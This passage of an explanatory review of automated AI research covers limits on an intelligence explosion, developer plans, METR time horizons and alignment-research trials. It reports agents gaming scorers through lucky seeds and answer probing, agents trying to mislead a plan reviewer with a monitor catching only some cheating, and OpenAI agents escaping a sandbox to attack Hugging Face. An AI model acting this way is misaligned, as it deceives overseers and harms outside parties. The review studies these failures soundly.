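times faster. Suppose that AI does 80% of a project a hundred times faster and people do the rest at their old speed. The project finishes only 4.8 times sooner, and the human part grows from 20% of the time to 96%. The law has the same form as the ρ = −1 case above.

Further progress then depends on automating more of the tasks that humans still do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology: AI does more research with each unit of computing power, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. When research needs every task, more efficient AI helps less and less unless that share keeps shrinking too. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could be a further limit.

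Cunningham and colleagues describe how the same problem could produce a short burst of growth. AI may quickly improve the parts of model training that are easy to score, such as the efficiency of low-level code. But if that code already runs at 50% of the theoretical maximum, it can at most double in speed. Progress then stalls until AI also improves the harder parts.

Full automation would not remove every delay. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. Many agents working at once also have to divide the work without repeating it. Copies of a model are easier to coordinate than people, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain from automation. After that, acceleration depends on how fast the tools for coordinating agents improve. The usual forecasts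 hold if these tools keep pace with the number of agents, but an explosion could come later or not at all if they lag.

### Judgement in open-ended research

Deciding what to do next may remain one of the slow parts of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage and separate GPU credits. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference submissions.

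The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses similar to the original authors', but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and wrote up the negative results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' own AI reviewers found many of the faults the human experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

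The agents had enough ideas, but they were bad at telling when one deserved a stronger test. People had already found a good question for them to work on.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. The core research team also discloses that it doubted runaway self-improvement beforehand. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but companies have since released stronger models. Other evidence on judgement is more favourable to AI. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. The results may be compatible, because choosing the next step in a project is easier than recognising that the whole project needs a new direction.

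Narayanan and Kapoor still expect fast progress on tasks that a computer can check, such as making models cheaper to run, but they don't expect this progress alone to produce broad self-improvement. They also expect new bottlenecks to appear as old ones disappear. Few people worried about electricity for data centres, for example, until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

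### Agents that do not learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, attributes much of the difficulty to models' lack of continual learning. In June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models, he wrote that it was hard to get normal humanlike labour out of them. A new employee gradually learns the job through corrections, while a model usually starts each session with the same weights. A research agent might therefore run a thousand experiments without gaining the feel for a problem that a scientist gets from fifty.

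In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as people do. In a December 2025 essay, Patel added that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in particular skills, such as using Excel, and that most of this effort is pointless if models will soon learn such skills for themselves. If they won't, human-level AI is not close. Patel is therefore cautious about the next few years, but is "explosively bullish" about the long term and does not appear to have revised this position in 2026.

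The dilemma seems too strict, because companies could profit from teaching skills in advance even if a better method were a few years away. Those skills might also help produce that method. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Patel that the problem lies in the systems around the model, and that giving the model better access to a user's information could produce something that feels like rapid learning by about 2027. But his later *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI's contribution to its own progress is real but will not cause a fast takeoff.

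Even learning on the job may have diminishing returns. Patel, in a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, imagines AI consultants that pool their experience. The first thousand would each learn a great deal, but the millionth might see almost nothing new. A related objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it.

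### What could loosen the cap

The ceiling in the formula is a multiple of K, but researchers care about how much they learn from their computing power. If better AI doubles what they learn from each experiment, the ceiling doubles too. There are already signs of this. On TasteVal, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. A gain of that size would raise a ceiling from 2 to 4.6.

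Smaller tests could help even more. If results from experiments a thousandth of the frontier size carry over to full scale, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one frontier-size experiment. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving does not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. For acceleration to continue, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

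Karpathy's changes carried over to a larger model, but even that was tiny by commercial standards. Some important improvements barely show up in small tests. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for initial training 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that this dependence on scale creates a computing bottleneck. It also finds that some earlier estimates of software progress were too low, which makes an explosion more likely. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models partly because they expected to have ever larger computers. With fixed hardware, they might look for different methods.

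History also counts against a low, unchanging ceiling. Between 2012 and 2025, computing power for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by perhaps three or four. If ρ were −1 and the two were in balance in 2025, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have raised output by less than 0.01%, which is hard to believe. This objection is much weaker if experiments must grow with the models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, so the main dispute is over how large a useful experiment has to be.

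Companies could test this by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. But doubling labour would reveal little, because the three cases in the table give 1.33, 1.40 and 1.47 times as much progress, which are too close for a noisy experiment or a manager's guess to separate. With a hundred times the labour, they give about 2, 6 and 35 times as much. A company could run a trial of that size with AI agents, though it could not hire enough human researchers for one.

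Trammell proposes a similar experiment, in which growing populations of agents try to speed up the training of a small language model over a fixed period. A company would also have to keep the computing power for experiments constant and check the winning changes in a frontier-sized training run to address the dispute over scale. Only a handful of companies have enough chips to do this. If the rate of progress levelled off at a few times its starting value, and better agents did not raise that level, that would be strong evidence for the cap. If the rate kept rising with the number of agents, computing power would be a much weaker reason to expect gradual progress.

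## The case for supervised automation and the case against building it

Companies are building automated researchers before anyone has settled how fast the results will come. The leading developers want to keep these systems under human supervision and use them to make AI safer. Others would rule out some kinds of agent, build a different kind of system, or prepare a way to slow the whole industry. The two camps overlap. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive both signed the best-known letter asking for the means to slow down.

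### What the developers propose

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes two stages. The first is a "research intern", a system that follows human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aimed to have one by September 2026 and reports that it has met this goal by its own measurements. The second, planned for March 2028, is an "automated AI researcher" that can advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

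The second definition is looser because it doesn't specify how long the tasks should be or limit how much people may help. Kahn takes it to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Neither definition includes a success rate, so an outsider would find it hard to dispute a claim by OpenAI that it had reached either stage. People at OpenAI still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

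OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and that capable, aligned systems could protect critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. It adds that these benefits don't necessarily make rapid recursive self-improvement desirable. It concedes that it does not yet know how to get there safely, and promises to slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

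In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in alignment has generally been closely linked to progress in AI. For example, researchers could not monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers, until models reasoned this way. If this pattern holds, a company that stopped building stronger models would also lose some of its means of making models safe.

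Pachocki's strongest argument for moving quickly is the need for defences against other people's AI. Kahn calls this circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The charge is partly fair, since every developer can make the same argument about the others, and the defence works only if the defending system is itself aligned. But if someone else is going to build dangerous agents anyway, a defender does need good systems. Pachocki warns against using defence as an excuse for recklessness, and he believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

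### Trials of automated alignment research

The developers' case is stronger if agents can already do useful safety research. Anthropic wants to automate this research so that it can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The company published two trials in 2026.

In the first, from April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

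PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

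The 0.97 probably overstates what the agents found. They could submit results as often as they liked, so the test data became partly practice data. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. They also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another method failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the problem was how they applied it.

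People chose the problem and built the datasets. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction, because otherwise the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main human job in this kind of research.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a broader trial run in August. The trial covered ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents repeatedly devised a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sent the result to a separate scorer.

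For each benchmark, the scorer measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 60% but have a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark. The scorer also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

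The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea. The April agents had benefited from human directions, although those were vaguer and the task was different.

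The last experiment comes closest to what the developers have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit. The Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. So the weaker model came close to matching Anthropic's full alignment training, at least on the ten failures in the audit.

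It is unclear whether that result would last. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning. Pachocki identifies this as a weak point of some current methods, because a model that seems aligned can learn to distort its reasoning once developers train it hard enough on difficult objectives.

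### Can people check the results?

In both trials, a program could score the outcome. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call such tasks "crisp" and argue that the most important parts of alignment research are "fuzzy", with no clear test of success. They think automated research could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

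A company has to decide whether an AI system is safe before releasing it, so it must rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and someone must judge what that evidence adds up to. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose the odds of a hidden goal start even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.1%. If they all depend on one shared assumption, so that the last nine add nothing, the chance is 33%. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions.

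Human reviewers may not catch an agent's errors, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that few people would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Chen and colleagues answer that their trial used an objective benchmark to test whether a fix worked. This is a good answer for the ten failures they chose, but people still had to decide that those benchmarks measured the right thing, which is a fuzzy task. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that new or rare failures have no benchmarks yet, and that some failures may appear only after days of work. Experiments on failures that appear late would be slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, which is one of the premises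 of the argument for catastrophe.

The August trial also shows how much depends on the monitor, the program that reviews the agents' work. It flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating, none of which were among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the flagged cases, so the 2.4% could leave out any kind of cheating that this model tends to overlook.

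Researchers could test the developers' plan before more depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can grade, to see whether an oversight method improves the non-experts' judgement. Researchers could also have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, then see whether a second team can find them.

### Which agents should nobody build?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of autonomy and object to building agents at the highest. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between steps, then how to use tools, then whether to continue. At the highest, it creates and runs new code.

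Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing, without running experiments, to see how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The researchers support semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, and want reliable ways to override them.

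Much of the argument depends on what counts as "fully autonomous". "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines it in the text as being able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". The paper's table of levels leaves out the constraints, so its top level would include autoresearch and ordinary coding agents, which are already widely used. If the constraints count, an agent that stays inside a sandbox is acceptable, and the dispute is about whether the sandbox will hold. Sandboxes don't always hold. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, where the paper's four authors worked.

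The paper's claim that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" looks weaker than it did in 2025. Wen and colleagues found during development that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow than when they planned their own work. This shows why a company racing its competitors would be tempted to loosen the limits on its agents, though it doesn't justify removing every limit, since the agents in the study still worked in sandboxes.

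### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate intelligence from agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not act in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and plan experiments. It could also check the actions of AI agents, or help people build more capable AI with less risk. Bengio therefore accepts a good deal of automation in research, but objects to using systems that may have goals of their own.

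Two features of current training could produce such goals. Language models learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and companies then reward the models for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both. Most of the training text would become records of the form "this person claimed X", so that the system treats human aims as something to explain. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world.

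When the predictor checks a proposed action, it compares the risk of going ahead with the risk of holding back. It blocks the action if

log-odds(harm if it goes ahead) − log-odds(harm if it does not) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. Suppose that an action raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The odds rise about tenfold, and the difference in log-odds is 2.3. With α set at 0.7, which allows the odds to roughly double, the system would block it.

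Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such coordinated errors are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and a predictor trained on data that omits a hazard may not recognise it. They specify what the relabelling of text must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. The design is careful, but there is no evidence yet that it can match the leading agents.

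Putting the predictor inside an agent raises further problems. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Bengio argued that the design could extend to capable agents and keep its safety guarantees. He called it absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors. Wiblin notes that critics say Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

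A single company could adopt the predictor as a check on its own agents if it worked and did not block too much useful work. Replacing agents altogether is harder, because rivals would have to give them up too. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible", and that even a safe method could be misused.

### Halting, slowing and preparing

Public appeals for restraint differ widely in what they propose. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter.

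In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies ask for much less. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories see a real risk that automated research will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would let people control the pace of automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes these as tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

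The letter had 1,224 signatures the next day and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. By one early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included many senior researchers.

The modest request attracted people who disagree about what should come next. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought companies had to coordinate to slow down "to survive". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, criticized the letter for "softpedaling". He thought security measures would be futile once self-improvement was properly under way.

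Some people already want companies to slow down. In September 2026, the sponsors of several state AI laws called on AI companies to coordinate their pace until alignment and safety have progressed (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, New York State Assembly, 2026). Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

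Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why such restraint is difficult. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. A company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer.

This is also a problem for the developers' case. OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face attack, so there is some evidence that it will keep its promise to slow down. But Pachocki writes that OpenAI is working towards self-improvement because he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that greatly accelerating research is right for the field as a whole. A company in that position will find it hard to stop for long unless its rivals stop too. Pachocki therefore wants mandatory safety standards, which auditors,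 governments or international bodies could enforce.

Ball thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Another OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, points out that companies coordinating a slowdown could run into competition law. They would also need a way to check on each other. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but an automated researcher can work for months inside a company's data centres without any release.

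## Does a longer run produce more discoveries?

An automated researcher that works for months won't necessarily discover much more than one that works overnight. It may run out of good ideas, or it may produce results faster than anyone can check them.

In 2024, agents ran out of useful things to do within hours. That year METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, and compared agents with 61 human experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The experts benefited far more from extra time than the agents did. The models tested, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it separates a fast start from steady progress.

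### How long a task can agents finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at the same task. METR fits a curve to the results, which has this form:

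p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so a two-day autoresearch run would not count as a two-day task. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that can be understood only by remembering the earlier ones.

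The latest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November. According to reporting by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold a year.

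The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their absolute level. METR's previous task set, introduced in January (METR, 2026), had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR therefore warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the recorded human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

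A tenfold increase in human time also does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This matters more for the early part of the trend than for recent models, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with human time above 30 minutes.

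The gap is larger between tasks that a program can score and tasks that need judgement. For its update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent could work usefully for a week on an open research question.

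### What more computing time buys

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of that judgement directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one GPU and at most 120 hours in total.

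Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked through the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt on each task became the baseline. The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

If a model takes 20 hours to match the best expert's final score after 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model cost $282 a run, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

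A model can reach a good result sooner without ending up with a better one. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Later hours have become more productive, however. After the 30th GPU-hour, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their solution, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's. Even so, most of Fable's runs gained nothing from the last quarter of their budget.

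Spending more time thinking may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions and rules for abandoning a failing experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38% and its cost by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes zero, so this is only a promising sign.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. They also found none among about 1,600 other experiments from the strongest runs. This may not be a limit specific to AI, because the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. All their submissions tuned, combined or modified existing methods. Forty hours on one GPU may favour that kind of work.

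Using the same coding agent for everyone separates research judgement from programming, but it doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 or the human experts would do better or worse if they had to write and debug their own experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this only for Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 with the separate coding agent and 0.80 when it did both jobs, a difference well within the noise.

The tasks also come with a quick and reliable scorer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scorer on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The agents didn't have to decide which problem was worth studying, either. *rTaste* (2026) tests that ability a little more by giving agents a published paper and letting them decide what to investigate.

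### Why running time does not measure research

Inside companies, agents already run for a long time in total. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or about 25 hours of agent time, equivalent to one agent per researcher working around the clock. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, while the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

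Very little of this output was high-level planning. When OpenAI sorted it by type of research work, writing code was the largest category in January, and technical help and experiment monitoring grew quickly afterwards. The share of planning may understate its importance, because an agent can choose an experiment in one sentence and then need thousands of words of code to run it. People also had to help with over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are far shorter than the week-long tasks in METR's latest results. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while a researcher's requests often depend on what the team already knows.

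A longer run does not necessarily produce more discoveries, because running time is an input to research. Total running time includes the two days an agent spends waiting for a model to train, and it grows tenfold when ten agents repeat the same failed experiment. It falls when an agent learns to finish the same work in half the time. The number of experiments is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number per person in August, but the company's computing power had also grown.

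### When a computer can check every step

The best evidence that persistence helps comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that the nontrivial zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. It concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

In August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical decision to the model. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. It proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line, up from a previous best of about 42%, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

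On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported further computer checks that confirmed both the original proof and a 76,000-line version from 25 November.

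*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert directed that effort, whereas in the August attempt the model made every mathematical choice itself and got only part of the way. The two efforts may have used different versions of Claude, so comparing them can't show how much the guidance mattered.

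Reliable checking makes persistence valuable because failed attempts do no harm. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of proving a difficult step each time it tries. Its chance of having succeeded is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. Lean rejects the failed proofs, so they waste only computing time.

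Now suppose that the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of failures. A thousand attempts would produce, on average, one correct result and 10 false ones. Five thousand would produce five correct results and 50 false ones. The longer run finds more correct results, but each accepted result still has only a one-in-11 chance of being correct.

Lean can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means, so mathematicians reviewing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September had to check this separately. Checking the statement is much less work than checking a long argument line by line, and most other fields have no comparable shortcut.

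### Ten weeks on one problem

Long runs look less impressive when progress depends on trying a different kind of idea. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent about ten weeks to improve an unusual neural network for recognising images. The agent tested roughly a hundred ideas, one at a time, and used about 2,400 GPU-hours. The researchers did not choose its experiments but occasionally changed its instructions, its tools or the size of the problem.

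On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first idea the agent adopted accounted for about 80% of that gain. It added a standard component that the starting network lacked. The agent's progress in the first phase then slowed sharply:

| Ideas tested | Ideas adopted | Average gain from each adopted idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 | 5.71 percentage points |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.32 |
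| 14–42 | 6 | 0.17 |

The agent never ran out of suggestions during those last 29 experiments, but it kept adjusting settings after that had stopped working. Progress resumed after the researchers let it search published papers and encouraged it to change the code. The share of its ideas that involved code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy improved by another 1.5 points. Because Safdar and Saadeldin changed the tools and instructions together, they can't say which mattered more.

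The agent also became cautious whenever a bold idea failed. It made several small, safe proposals in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold one, and tried nothing ambitious until a person prompted it. Near the end, it repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different method, then proposed another variation on the one it had.

Safdar and Saadeldin blame most of this narrowness on the experiment loop. An agent that must keep or discard each change immediately can't pursue two designs side by side, or discover that two ideas that failed separately work well together. The caution after failures seems to come from the agent itself, since nothing in the loop required it. This was a single run, and a newer model might behave differently. There was also no human comparison, and a person might have reached a similar plateau.

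There is other evidence that managing ideas better can save time. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups related ideas, estimates which groups are promising, and divides its remaining experiments between strong ideas and neglected ones. It also checks that the code implements the idea being tested, so that a programming mistake doesn't discredit a good idea. On ten research tasks, the system reached the best competing system's score up to 3.1 times faster. A developer can therefore sometimes gain more from reorganising a run than from doubling its length.

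### The best of 700 worthless changes

An agent can mistake luck for progress even if it never tries to game its scorer. Otherwise identical training runs give slightly different results because the starting weights and the order of the data usually vary at random. If this noise is normally distributed, a worthless change has about a 0.135% chance of looking at least three standard deviations better than the baseline. An agent that tries 700 such changes will therefore see about one result that good, on average (700 × 0.00135 ≈ 0.95).

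The table shows what to expect from runs of different lengths. The last column is for an agent that keeps every change that beats its best score so far.

| Worthless changes tried | Apparent gain of the luckiest, in standard deviations | Changes the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 700 | 3.1 | 6 |
| 7,000 | 3.8 | 8 |

Even if an agent discovered nothing, luck alone would lead it to keep about six changes in a 700-experiment run, about half of them in the first 30 or so experiments. The progress chart would show quick early gains followed by a long plateau. Karpathy's agent kept about 20 changes from a run of this size, and repeat runs on a larger model supported the overall improvement. Luck can't explain that result, but it could explain some of the individual changes.

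Luck can also hide real discoveries. After a worthless change sets a record 3.1 standard deviations too high, a later change with a true benefit of one standard deviation has less than a 2% chance of beating it, because it needs 2.1 standard deviations of luck to do so.

The first remedy is to run the winner again with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. If the agent repeats a worthless change nine times, the average of the new scores will usually fall within two-thirds of a standard deviation of zero. This average must exclude the original score, which the agent selected for being high. Repeating every change would take a lot of compute, but repeating only the 20 best of 700 changes nine times each adds 180 runs, about a quarter more. The agent should also rerun its current best version, so that it doesn't compare later changes with a lucky score.

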